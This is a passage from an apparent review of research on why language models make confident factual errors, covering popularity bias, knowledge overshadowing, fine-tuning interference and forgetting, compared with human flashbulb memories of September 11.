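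For films, ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern. Its typical wrong director had a popularity score of 5, while the typical right one had 21. The paper's title, *Popular but Wrong*, therefore describes ChatGPT's errors about birthplaces much better than its errors about directors. In the other five models, between 48% and 64% of the wrong directors were more popular than the right ones, which is a weak tendency at most.

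To find out which wrong answers the models were most confident in, the researchers calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things vary together after allowing for other factors. The table gives the range of these correlations across models, for wrong answers only. A higher number means that confidence rose more closely with the given measure.

| Measure | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
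|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence of the wrong answer with the subject | .18 to .50 | .14 to .66 | −.10 to .04 |
| Popularity of the wrong answer | −.11 to .31 | −.01 to .21 | −.10 to .10 |

For films and songs, all six models were more confident in a wrong answer when it often appeared with the subject. For example, a model might name a film's producer as its director. This fits the errors that Cheang and colleagues traced to strong associations, such as saying that Obama was born in Chicago. The popularity of the wrong answer had a weaker and less consistent relation to confidence, and for ChatGPT the relation was slightly negative in all three sets.

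Neither measure predicted confidence in wrong birthplaces. Ni and colleagues suggest that players and cities appear together so rarely that differences in co-occurrence hardly matter. That is plausible, but the main finding still held for only two of the three kinds of fact. The finding did not weaken with size among the Qwen2.5 models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters.

### Correcting confidence with popularity

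The subject of a question and the model's answer appeared together in many more documents when the answer was right. For songs, the title and the performer Llama named typically appeared together in 27 documents when the answer was right and in one when it was wrong. Checking how often the pair appeared together in Wikipedia separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did for films and songs (about 87% correct, compared with 81% or 82%), but worse for birthplaces.

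Ni and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether an answer was correct, using the model's confidence, the popularity of the subject and the answer, and how often the two occur together. The average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and the calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

Most of that improvement did not depend on popularity. Isotonic regression, a standard method that replaces each level of confidence with the accuracy observed at about that level, cut the average confidence in wrong answers to 0.305 without any information about the subject. Its calibration error was also slightly lower, at 0.038. The models' overconfidence was regular enough that anyone with a set of marked answers could have corrected for it.

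Popularity helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration left AUROC at 0.84, and adding co-occurrence raised it to 0.88. This gain is much smaller than the fall from 0.765 to 0.254 suggests.

The gain was even smaller when the models estimated popularity themselves. The study also can't show that popularity causes confidence, and it covers only models from 2024 or earlier.

### Multiple-choice questions with famous wrong options

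Abdallah and colleagues make the stronger claim that models systematically prefer famous wrong answers. They built a multiple-choice test called PopMCQ from 12,210 questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers, which the researchers ranked by Wikipedia page views. They then made several versions of each question, keeping the right answer but changing the three wrong options. The wrong options were random in one version, all more popular than the right answer in another, and all less popular in a third.

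One study tested 22 open models. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on the version of the test with more popular wrong options, it reports a correlation of −.89 between being right and the popularity of the chosen option. The average correlation across all the models was about the same.

The design nearly guarantees this result. In that version the right answer is always the least popular option, so every error is a choice of a more popular one. Random guessing would also produce a strongly negative correlation. On one question set, Gemma-3-1B performed close to chance, with 24.8% correct against the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and its correlation was −.92.

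Two other figures have the same problem. The paper's abstract says that models chose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time, but the model behind that figure was wrong 69% of the time, and all the wrong options were popular. The researchers also report that when models got a question wrong despite being able to answer it without options, they chose something more popular than the right answer 99.8% of the time, but in this version all the wrong options were more popular than the right answer.

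A fairer test is whether accuracy falls when the wrong options become more famous. The table gives the percentage of right answers on the 874 questions from one source, MuSiQue.

| Model | Random wrong options | More popular wrong options | Less popular wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
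| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

The small models did no worse with famous wrong options, and Gemma did better. Across all 22 open models and all four sources, average accuracy rose from 42.5% to 43.8%. Abdallah and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can rise, and suggest that some very famous options are so unrelated to the question that a model can easily rule them out.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 7. Drops that large are unlikely to be due to chance with 874 questions, so these two models were probably biased toward famous names. It isn't clear why stronger models would be affected when weaker ones are not. The researchers scored the open models using probabilities and the commercial ones using written letters, but they compared each model only with itself.

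Abdallah and colleagues also argue that the effect is real because about 29% of the errors models made with more popular wrong options were on questions the same model got right with less popular ones. But average accuracy was nearly the same in both versions, 43.8% and 43.3%, so there must have been about as many questions that models got right only with the more popular wrong options. Changing the options probably changes some answers regardless of popularity.

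They also propose a correction that lowers the probability of popular options. It raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8% on the version where the wrong options are all more popular than the correct one, but always choosing the least popular option would score 100% there. With random wrong options, the correction raised accuracy by only about 7 points.

On PopMCQ's MuSiQue questions with more popular wrong options, the models were no more confident when they chose famous names than when they chose obscure ones. Their average confidence was 0.53 when they chose one of the least popular options, 0.57 for moderately popular ones and 0.52 for the most popular. This is PopMCQ's most useful result on overconfidence, and its design did not force it. The models' accuracy on the most popular choices was only 3.5%, but that again follows from how the researchers chose the options.

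### Accuracy falls faster than confidence

The review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research by Zhang and others in which error rates rose steadily as a subject's popularity fell, but confidence did not fall in proportion.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found the same pattern in product recommendations. Models recommended products to Amazon customers and stated their confidence, and the researchers checked whether each product was in the catalog. When a customer's target item was among the most popular, about half of the recommendations from both Mistral and Claude were in the catalog. When it was among the least popular, the share fell to 28% for Mistral and 40% for Claude, but average stated confidence hardly changed. The effect was smaller for restaurant and business listings from Yelp. Recommending a product isn't the same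 as recalling a fact, but this study used stated confidence instead of token probabilities, so the pattern does not depend on one way of measuring confidence.

Llama 4 Scout is a partial exception to the fall in accuracy on obscure subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped 600 subjects by popularity, measured by the number of facts recorded about them in Wikidata, and compared what three models could produce about each. Between 51% and 54% of Llama 4 Scout's statements were correct in every group, but it produced at most 8% of the recorded facts. When a model can mention any facts about a subject, its output may be limited to the few it has learned, whereas a question about a birthplace requires a specific fact. The effect of popularity differed between the three models, so accuracy may not fall in the same way for every model.

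Models also make highly confident errors about common facts, and these seem to differ from their errors about obscure ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a probability of at least 0.95. For each error, the researchers checked where the first token of the right answer ranked among all the tokens the model could have chosen. On common facts, it typically ranked 5th or 6th. On the obscure facts in PopQA, it typically ranked 42nd for Mistral and 16th for Qwen, and for about a third of Mistral's errors it ranked outside the top 100.

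A model that is confidently wrong about a famous subject has often learned the right answer but given it too little probability, as when Llama answered "the Arctic fox" in tests by Simhi and colleagues. If the subject is obscure, the model may not have learned the right answer at all. Its stated confidence can be the same in both cases, so a user can't tell from it whether rephrasing the question is likely to help.

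### Recall of notable news events

Most of these questions concern people, films and places. Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025), in *TiEBe*, tested recall of news events instead. They collected the news articles cited on Wikipedia's pages about each year's notable events, covering 2015 to April 2025 for 22 countries and the world as a whole, and had the model DeepSeek-V3 write questions from them. This produced 17,370 questions in English, and they also translated about a third of them into local languages.

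All of these events were notable enough for a Wikipedia list, but the nine models were far more accurate on some countries' events than on others'. In 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points, in places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. Restricting the test to events before 2023, which all the models' training data covered, reduced the largest gap by only one point. Accuracy on these earlier events correlated .73 with a country's economic output and only .15 with its population. This is probably because news media and Wikipedia cover rich countries more thoroughly, although Almeida and colleagues did not measure coverage directly.

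An event's age mattered less. Accuracy was fairly steady for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for later ones, as the models' training data ran out. GPT-4.1 scored 14 points higher than the older GPT-4o overall but only 2 points higher on events before 2023, so most of its advantage came from more recent events.

DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers, and its grades differed from a human's on 11.5% of a sample of 200, usually because it was too strict. That error rate is too low to explain gaps of 40 points.

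TiEBe records refusals but not confidence. Most models refused more often on events from 2023 onward, as a developer would want for events after a model's knowledge cutoff. But a model could refuse questions about events that are too recent and still be overconfident about an older event that barely appeared in its training data.

Models are more likely to know about events that caused a large burst of attention. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* reports a test of 36 models on 258 news events from 2021 to 2023. A model counted as recognizing an event if it stated at least one specific, correct fact that it could not have guessed from the question. Recognition depended mainly on the event's highest daily number of Wikipedia readers, which explained 34% of the variation between events. The length of time people kept reading added less than 5 percentage points. The researchers think most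 documents naming an event appear at the height of the news, which would favor the sudden, shocking events that produce flashbulb memories.

The same study asked models which of two names they recognized better. Their answers tracked how widely known each name was across all the models, with a correlation of about .6. Among names that a model had shown it knew, its answers had almost no relation to its own record. Models from three companies agreed with one another more closely than with the measured results. A model's claim to know a subject well therefore seems to reflect the subject's fame more than what that model can recall. This is the best evidence that fame can inflate a model's stated familiarity, although the study asked about recognizing names, not confidence in a particular answer.

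### Small details of heavily covered subjects

None of these studies compares a model's confidence in central and peripheral facts about the same event, such as the number of planes and the names of the airlines in the September 11 attacks. The closest evidence comes from questions about small details of subjects that are constantly in the news.

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gathered such questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. They mainly studied forecasting, but they also gave each model 100 events from before its knowledge cutoff and asked whether it recognized the event and what the outcome was. Examples include the highest temperature in Miami on August 29, 2023, and President Biden's approval rating the next day. Biden was very famous, but few documents give his approval rating for that particular day.

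The models recalled entertainment events best and did poorly on weather and politics. In politics and economics, GPT-5 was right about every event it reported recognizing. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported recognizing events in every category, but nearly all of their answers about weather and politics were wrong.

Some errors were close to the truth. When asked which song topped the Billboard Hot 100 on July 13, 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that Olivia Rodrigo's "Vampire" had replaced Morgan Wallen's "Last Night". But it took this from the chart dated July 15 and treated the two dates as the same. The researchers conclude that models often keep the general association but lose the exact date, much as Neisser remembered a sports broadcast but got the sport wrong.

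This test is small, with only 100 events split among several categories. A model's report that it recognizes an event also differs from a probability for its answer. But the results are evidence against any general claim that a subject's fame makes models overconfident about its details. GPT-5 recognized fewer events in these categories and was right about them, while two other models from the same year claimed knowledge they did not have.

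A false detail in the question can also mislead a model. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on questions about real news events, then subtly changed facts in the questions, as someone with an imperfect memory might. Models that had scored at least 95% on the original questions scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. These chatbots could search the web, and most of their errors on the ordinary questions came from finding the wrong source or missing the right one, so the result does not measure only what they had stored in their weights.

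The best evidence from current models comes from a task that should not have required memory. Chen and colleagues showed 27 models satellite and aerial images of 43 places that had suffered disasters, and asked whether the buildings were damaged. Half of the images were taken before the disaster, when every building was intact, and for these the models wrongly reported damage 7.4% of the time. The rate rose to 12.6% when the question named the place without mentioning any disaster, and to 21.6% when it also gave the date of the disaster. Naming a place with no well-known disaster lowered the rate to 2.5%.

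The effect was larger for disasters that the models knew more about, with a correlation of .55, and it was largest for the 2020 explosion in Beirut. The researchers also tested models on recent disasters they didn't recognize. For the open models, naming the places and dates of those disasters did not increase false reports, but attaching the places and dates of famous disasters to the same images raised the rate of false reports from 6% to 24%. The errors therefore seem to come from what the models had learned about particular events.

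The models were also confident in these errors. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the median was 85 for false reports prompted by the place and date, compared with 90 for correct reports of real damage. Withholding damage reports rated below 95 left some of the effect and sharply reduced the number of damaged sites the models found. Asking five times and keeping only unanimous answers did not reduce the effect, as one would expect if the models repeat the same error each time.

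The effect varied widely between models. Adding the place and date raised GPT-6.1 Sol's false reports from 22% to 54% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 6% to 13%, but hardly changed Claude Haiku 5.5's. Among open models from the same families, larger ones tended to show a larger effect, probably because they knew more about the disasters.

This is the closest these studies come to showing that a famous event can produce confident errors about a detail. But the models were describing a picture rather than recalling the event, and their ratings apply only to what they reported seeing. To measure what the open models knew, Chen and colleagues also asked them five questions about each disaster: its date, cause, scale, worst-hit locality and one reported detail. They combined the answers with two other measures into a single score but did not use the models' confidence in their answers, so the score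 can't show whether a model that knows the date of the Beirut explosion is just as sure of a minor detail it gets wrong.

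## How similar events get mixed up

Conflation means attaching a true detail of one event to another, such as giving one earthquake's death toll when asked about a different earthquake. An invented detail, by contrast, doesn't come from any event. Claude 3.5 Haiku made an error much like conflation when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper by other people. DeepSeek-V3 was probably inventing when it gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

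Conflated details are harder to catch because a search for one turns up real reports of another event, which a hurried reader may take as confirmation. Conflation is also hard to prove. A wrong guess can match another event by accident, especially if it is a date, since something happened on every date. So a researcher needs evidence that the other event influenced the answer.

### Remembering the wrong occasion

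In *Consistency of flashbulb memories of September 11 over long delays*, Kvavilashvili, Mirani and colleagues describe several likely time-slice errors, in which people mistake a later occasion of hearing the news for the first. They interviewed 124 British adults by telephone within eleven days of the attacks, and again in the summers of 2003 and 2004.

One participant first reported hearing the news on the car radio after a shopping trip. Two years later, the same person recalled, with a confidence of 9 out of 10, learning of it on September 12 while queuing at an airport to check in for a flight to Nîmes. Another participant first heard the news from two women in a school playground at 2:45 p.m., but later remembered hearing it from a man at a dry cleaner's at about three o'clock. Both people had probably heard the news on both occasions.

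The best-supported case is a man who first said that a secretary had told him the news in the general office. Two weeks later he repeated this and added that he had then met a colleague on the stairs. In 2003 and 2004 he said the colleague had told him. The colleague, who was also in the study, reported leaving his own office at about that time to tell people.

Accounts that changed this much were rare. Kvavilashvili and colleagues counted a major distortion when at least two main features, such as the place and the informant, differed from the first account. They found 11 (9%) in 2003 and nine (7%) in 2004. Four of the 11 people gave accounts in 2004 that were closer to their original ones, so the memory of the first occasion had probably survived alongside a later one. In 2004 one social worker gave both versions, saying he remembered learning of the attacks at his office and also while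 riding his scooter.

In most of these cases, the researchers had to infer that the later occasion was real. As a better test, they propose asking people in the first interview about every time they heard the news that day. A later account that matched none of those occasions would look more like an invention.

Memories of everyday life are easier to check. In *Flashbulb Memories*, Greenberg (2010) describes a study in which Bill Brewer had people keep diaries and later asked what they had been doing at particular times. The participants often gave a fairly accurate account of a completely different time. Greenberg also mentions John Dean, the White House lawyer who testified about the Watergate scandal. Dean's memories seemed vivid and detailed, but recordings later showed that he tended to combine remarks from conversations on different days.

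Conflation may also explain why memories of the O. J. Simpson verdict seemed to get so much worse between 15 and 32 months after it. As Kvavilashvili and colleagues point out, citing an earlier objection by Horn, a civil trial ended in a second Simpson verdict 16 months after the first. People questioned at 15 months had heard only one verdict, but those questioned at 32 months had heard two and may have described the wrong one. No one has shown that they did, but the possibility weakens the Simpson results as evidence that memories keep deteriorating after the first year.

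### George W. Bush's memory of the first plane

On December 4, 2001, a boy at a public meeting in Orlando asked President Bush about the morning of September 11. Bush said he had watched on a television outside a Florida classroom as the first plane hit the World Trade Center, and had thought, "there's one terrible pilot" (CNN, 2001).

Greenberg compares this with two later accounts. On December 20, Bush told the *Washington Post* that his adviser Karl Rove had brought him the news, and that it had sounded like an accident involving a small plane. On January 5, 2002, he again said he had seen the first plane hit on television.

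Bush could not have seen the first crash on television at that hour, because no station had footage of it. A camera crew working on something else had filmed it, but as far as Greenberg could determine, the film did not become available until September 12. Bush's December 20 account fits the 9/11 Commission's finding, as reported in American RadioWorks' *The Shootdown Order*, that someone told him about a small twin-engine plane just before he was due to read to the children.

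Greenberg attributes Bush's story to a time-slice error, though some websites took it as proof that Bush had watched the attackers' own film of the crash. Bush presumably saw footage of the crash many times in the following months, and it was more memorable than an adviser's remark. A television at the school also showed the aftermath of the first crash, and Bush may have added the crash itself to that scene. He said "the TV was obviously on," which sounds more like an inference than a memory.

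The memory may have another source. A photograph in the George W. Bush Library shows Bush and his staff at the school that morning, watching news coverage of the second plane hitting the South Tower. So he probably did see a plane hit the World Trade Center on television there, but it was the second plane. If he was remembering that scene, he mixed up two similar events as well as two occasions.

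Neither explanation can be tested on one man's memory, but the mistake was common. Greenberg cites a study by Kathy Pezdek in which 73% of people said they had seen footage of the first crash on September 11 itself. In a study by Hans Crombag and colleagues, 60% of people said they had seen footage of an El Al plane crashing in Amsterdam, although no such footage exists. The Amsterdam result can't be a simple time-slice error, because the crash was never broadcast later. People may have conflated pictures of the wreckage with film of other accidents, or invented the footage by imagining the crash.

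Bush's memory of hearing about the second crash stayed the same. In all three accounts, he was sitting in the classroom when his chief of staff, Andrew Card, told him that America was under attack. Many newspapers had published a photograph of Card whispering in Bush's ear, which may have helped keep that memory consistent.

### When many facts share a cue

A cue is whatever prompts a memory, such as a name in a question. The psychologist John Anderson found that people take longer to recognize a fact when they have learned other facts about the same person or place. He called this the fan effect, because associations fan out from a concept. If someone has learned only that the lawyer is in the park, the cue "lawyer" leads to one place. If they have also learned that the lawyer is in the bank, the cue leads to two places, and each is harder to retrieve. Later work found that people also make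 more mistakes with such facts.

In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) tried this and other classic memory tasks on language models. They gave GPT-4 a list of 32 facts, each placing a person in a location, then asked it 64 questions such as "Is the lawyer in the park?" Half of the questions matched a fact on the list. The others paired a person with somebody else's location, so a yes counted as a conflation.

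GPT-4's accuracy fell from .991 when each person and location appeared in one fact to .915 when each appeared in two, an increase from fewer than one error per 64 questions to between five and six. The accuracy figure combines wrong yeses with wrong noes, so it doesn't show how many errors were conflations. Cao and colleagues measured only accuracy, though they describe the result as slower retrieval.

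Another task tests whether people remember words that were not on a list they were given. The experimenter presents a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream", whose words all relate to a missing word, "sleep". Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott made the task well known in 1995. In one of their experiments, people recalled the missing word 55% of the time. On a later recognition test, they said they recognized the missing words about as often as words that had been on the lists.

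Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4 eight of these 15-word lists. It correctly accepted every listed word, but it also wrongly accepted the missing related words at a rate of .114, compared with .053 for other unlisted words. The researchers call this highly consistent with human behavior. GPT-4 did make the same kind of error as people, but much less often, accepting only about one of the eight missing words. The smaller Mistral and Llama models accepted almost none.

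The lists were in the prompt, so these tasks tested how well the models read, not what was stored in their weights. A person in the same position would have the list on the desk during the test. This probably explains why some human weaknesses didn't appear. Neither arithmetic problems between the list and the test nor a word's position in the list affected how well the models recognized listed words. Replacing names with random strings of letters and numbers hardly affected GPT-4 either.

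The results are still relevant to models that search the web. Such a model may retrieve several articles about similar events, and the fan effect in GPT-4 suggests it could attach a detail from one article to the event in another. The GPT-4 version tested dates from January 2024, though, and newer models may make fewer of these errors.

### Overshadowing

A model can also mix up facts stored in its weights. In an error called overshadowing, a more frequent fact replaces a rarer one that shares most of its wording. This is narrower than a general preference for popular answers, because the wrong answer comes from a similarly worded fact.

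Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied this with pairs of fact sets. All the statements in a pair share some words, but each also has words of its own. The statements in the larger set all lead to one answer, and those in the smaller set lead to another. The facts were made up so that the models could not already know them. In one example, five statements about different events all gave the location as Dubai, and a sixth gave Istanbul. After training, a model tends to answer "Dubai" even when the question describes the Istanbul event.

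Zhang and colleagues measured this with two probabilities. The recall rate, RR, is the probability that the model answers "Dubai" when asked about a Dubai event. The hallucination rate, HR, is the probability that it answers "Dubai" when asked about the Istanbul event. The relative hallucination rate is:

R = HR / RR

R is 0 if the model never gives the common answer to the rare question, and 1 if it answers "Dubai" as often for the Istanbul event as for the Dubai ones, in which case the distinctive words have no effect. Dividing by RR matters because a model that had barely learned "Dubai" would rarely give that answer to any question.

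To control exactly how often each fact appeared, the researchers trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. They varied the popularity ratio P, which is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones, from 2:1 to 100:1. R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of P:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

Here α sets how steeply R rises, and P_c is the ratio at which the line reaches zero. Because of the logarithm, going from 5:1 to 10:1 raises R by as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The models made these errors even though their training data contained no contradictions or false reports.

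The two attacks on the World Trade Center can illustrate the arithmetic. The attack in 2001 killed about 2,750 people there, and the truck bombing in 1993 killed six. Suppose that a model's training text states the first figure 20 times as often as the second, that α is 0.1 with natural logarithms, and that P_c is 1 (all of these numbers are invented):

R = 0.1 × ln(20) ≈ 0.30

If the model gives the 2001 figure with a probability of 0.90 when asked about 2001, it will give the same figure with a probability of about 0.27 when asked about 1993. Doubling the imbalance to 40:1 would raise R to about 0.37, while halving R to 0.15 would require reducing the imbalance to about 4.5:1. A current model would probably give the correct figure for both attacks, but its training data may contain far less about other pairs of similar events.

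The wording of the question matters too. Zhang and colleagues define the relative length L as the total number of shared and distinctive tokens divided by the number of distinctive ones. R also rose in line with the logarithm of L. "How many people died in the attack on the World Trade Center in 1993?" has 14 words, and only "1993" separates it from the question about 2001, so L is 14 if each word counts as a token. "How many people died in the 1993 truck bomb attack on the World Trade Center?" has three distinctive words out of 15, so L falls to 5. If the law applies, users can make this error less likely by adding details that fit only the event they mean.

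Zhang and colleagues checked their law by fine-tuning existing models, which means training them further on a smaller set of data. This data included the times and places of made-up events. The law, fitted on random tokens, predicted R in these models with an average error of 8.0% of the actual value. For a true R of 0.50, it would typically predict a value between 0.46 and 0.54.

That is good evidence for the law within the range they tested, but it can't hold at every ratio. R should not rise much above 1, because nothing would lead a model to give the common answer more often to the rare question than to the common one. With the invented numbers above, the formula reaches 1 at a ratio of about 22,000:1 and keeps rising, and real events may differ in coverage by that much. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot accurately count how often a given fact appears in a large, messy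 body of text.

Their evidence from models trained on ordinary text is more anecdotal. When asked who wrote a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", DeepSeek-V3 named the lead author of a different, better-known paper on scaling laws. When asked to name outstanding male nurses, the open model OLMo included a woman and some soccer players. These errors look like overshadowing, but a few chosen examples can't show how common overshadowing is.

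The rarer fact is not always lost. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that compares the model's probabilities for the full question with its probabilities when the distinctive words are hidden. It then favors the answers that depend on those words:

adjusted score = log P(answer | full question) − log P(answer | question with distinctive words hidden)

In the World Trade Center example, the 2001 figure would be the likely answer with "1993" hidden, so the method would lower that figure's score. On the researchers' own test of overshadowing, the method raised Mistral's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5%. That test is built around rare answers, which favors a method that penalizes common ones. Like the adjustment that Simhi and colleagues tried, the method adds no facts and can only produce answers the model already had.

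### Whether larger models overshadow more

Zhang and colleagues also found that R rose with the logarithm of model size, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models compress what they learn more efficiently, and that this merges rare facts into similar common ones.

Larger models can have a higher R and still recall more facts, because R does not measure how often a model answers the rare question correctly. A small model that has learned neither fact well may give an unrelated wrong answer, which doesn't raise R. The table uses invented numbers to show how a larger model could have a higher R and still be more accurate.

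| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Common question: common answer (RR) | 60% | 95% |
| Rare question: right answer | 15% | 60% |
| Rare question: common answer (HR) | 15% | 35% |
| Rare question: some other wrong answer | 70% | 5% |
| R = HR / RR | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The larger model in the table makes fewer than half as many errors on the rare question, but most of its errors are conflations. If real models follow this pattern, larger models make fewer but more plausible errors, since a conflated answer is true of a similar event. This is only a possible reconciliation, because Zhang and colleagues do not report the share of rare questions that each model answered correctly.

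In satellite-image tests by Chen and colleagues, the names of famous disasters also tended to mislead larger open models more. However, the largest model that Zhang and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters, and its training data was tiny compared with a commercial model's, so their law gives little basis for predicting how often a leading model of late 2026 lets one event overshadow another.

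### New facts that damage old ones

In overshadowing, a model learns both facts but gives the more common one. Learning new facts can also interfere with those a model already answers correctly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had consistently got right. Its accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unfamiliar ones. When the researchers trained it without the unfamiliar facts, accuracy stayed high.

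The loss might have occurred because the model was running out of capacity, because training had taught it to answer even when it lacked the facts, or because the new facts interfered with similar old ones. To test these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. They made some of the names from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Other places had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

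When the model learned a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on the real places it had already learned fell by 39 points. Facts about random identifiers lowered that accuracy by at most 4 points, even with a million of them. The model learned all of the new facts in both cases. Limited capacity or a tendency to answer every question should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both cases, so interference is the better explanation.

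Kaplan and colleagues then made some names only partly realistic by replacing one or two of their tokens with random ones. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal vectors for each kind of name were to its vectors for real cities, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The table shows how much accuracy fell after the model learned 10,000 facts using each kind of name.

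| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The country names mattered much less. With a million new facts, the researchers tried real countries, invented countries and random labels as the answers. With each kind of answer, the model's score fell by 38 to 41 points when the facts used realistic place names and by about 4 when they used random identifiers.

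They explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a vector for each name to an answer. Training on a new fact strengthens its answer for the new name, and also for any other name with a similar vector:

change in an answer's score for an old name = learning rate × push toward or away from that answer × similarity of the two names' vectors

Bergadena's vector is similar to Milan's, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model slightly toward "Greece" when a question mentions Milan. A million such facts can together overturn the right answer. A random identifier has a less similar vector, so learning a fact about it barely changes the model's answers about Milan. Kaplan and colleagues say their explanation predicts which facts will be damaged most, but not how badly.

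The headline figures count every lost answer, whatever replaced it, so they don't show how many errors were conflations. The study also used places and countries instead of news events. If the same happens with events, training a model on reports of a new earthquake could make its answers about an earlier one less accurate, especially if the reports of both are worded similarly.

Larger models lost fewer points in this study. Compared with versions trained only on known facts, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters lost 11 to 12 points, while the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen lost about 18. This doesn't contradict the claim that larger models overshadow more, because the study measured lost answers instead of R. It does show that larger models can retain more of the facts they already know.

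Developers can also prevent most of the damage. When Kaplan and colleagues penalized the small Qwen model for moving away from an earlier copy's probabilities, it lost 2 points instead of about 15 and still learned nearly as many new facts.

Without that protection, accuracy fell more on facts that a model recalled less reliably. The two larger models lost 18 to 19 points on questions they had answered correctly under some prompts but not others. Minor details of a news event probably belong in this group more often than its central facts, because fewer documents mention them.

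## Whether errors persist or get corrected

In the September 11 surveys, people usually repeated their errors about how they had heard the news, while outside sources corrected most of their errors about the attack's central facts. Before researchers can test whether a language model's errors last as long, they have to decide what corresponds, for a model, to the years between surveys.

### What counts as time for a model

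A model's weights stay fixed after release and a conversation does not alter them, so the model begins every conversation in the same state. If someone asks a model in January to name the airlines hijacked on September 11, and asks again in December, the model gives the possible answers the same probabilities both times, as long as the wording, the settings and any other text in front of it are the same. The two answers can still differ, but only because the software picks tokens at random.

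When a user points out a mistake, the model may give the right answer for the rest of that conversation, but it can make the same mistake with the next user. Notes that a system saves between conversations can carry a correction forward, but they don't change the model's weights.

A model's errors can change when its developer trains it further or replaces it with a new version. An answer can also become outdated as the world changes after the knowledge cutoff. Further training is the closest match to a person's life between surveys, since it updates the same model on new text and researchers can question that model before and after. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) compares a model's answers to the same questions before and after each of the later stages of training. A new version is a weaker match. If the developer trained it from scratch on different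 text, a changed answer is more like a disagreement between two people than a change in one person's memory.

Further training is only loosely like the passing of time, because developers usually shuffle the training text. A model may process a twentieth-anniversary article about September 11 before a report from the day of the attacks.

### How facts fade during training

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learned and forgot individual facts. They resumed training OLMo, an open model, from copies saved at different stages, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. The model processed some passages ten times, 100 training steps apart, and others only once.

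Each exposure quickly raised the probability that the model gave to the right words in a test sentence. The probability then fell as training continued on other text. The researchers measured how much of the gain survived:

share retained = (log probability now − log probability before the first exposure) / (peak log probability after the last exposure − log probability before the first exposure)

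If the log probability was −8 before the first exposure, −5 at the peak and −6.5 later (invented numbers), the model has kept half of its gain.

The share retained fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the model lost about as much between 100 and 1,000 steps after the peak as between 1,000 and 10,000. People's accounts of hearing about September 11 also changed most in the first year, but many unrelated processes start fast and slow down, so the similar curves are weak evidence of a similar cause. The model generally forgot faster when it had seen passages repeated word for word than when it had seen them paraphrased.

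Chang and colleagues use these results to explain why models know popular facts best, though their explanation is still a hypothesis. If a fact comes up often, each exposure adds to what remains of the gain from the last one. If the gaps are too long, the gain disappears before the next exposure, and the model never learns the fact however long training continues.

A model can still forget facts that are repeated often in its training data, though. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps as it trained on Wikipedia. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts in the most frequent group, which had appeared in at least 1,000 passages, and learned 8% of those that had appeared in ten or fewer. A fact counted as known if the model answered at least one question about it correctly, so some of these changes may only reflect answers that alternated between right and wrong.

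### Hidden and erased facts

A model that stops giving the right answer may still have the fact in its weights. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B. They then trained it only on new people, whose details overlapped with group B's. The model's recall of group A collapsed, then partly recovered even though no one from group A reappeared in training. After that, it slowly declined.

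The researchers explain this by separating two effects of the new training on the model's internal vector for each old fact:

vector now = original vector + shift shared by all the facts + change specific to this fact

At first the shared shift dominates. It pushes every answer toward the kind the new facts need, which hides the facts about group A without erasing them. Once the model has learned the new facts, a step that rescales its vectors causes training to undo most of the shift, and the old answers return. The fact-specific changes keep building up and cause the slow decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift, the collapse disappeared. When the new people's details overlapped with those of both A and B, recall of both groups declined steadily, with no collapse and recovery.

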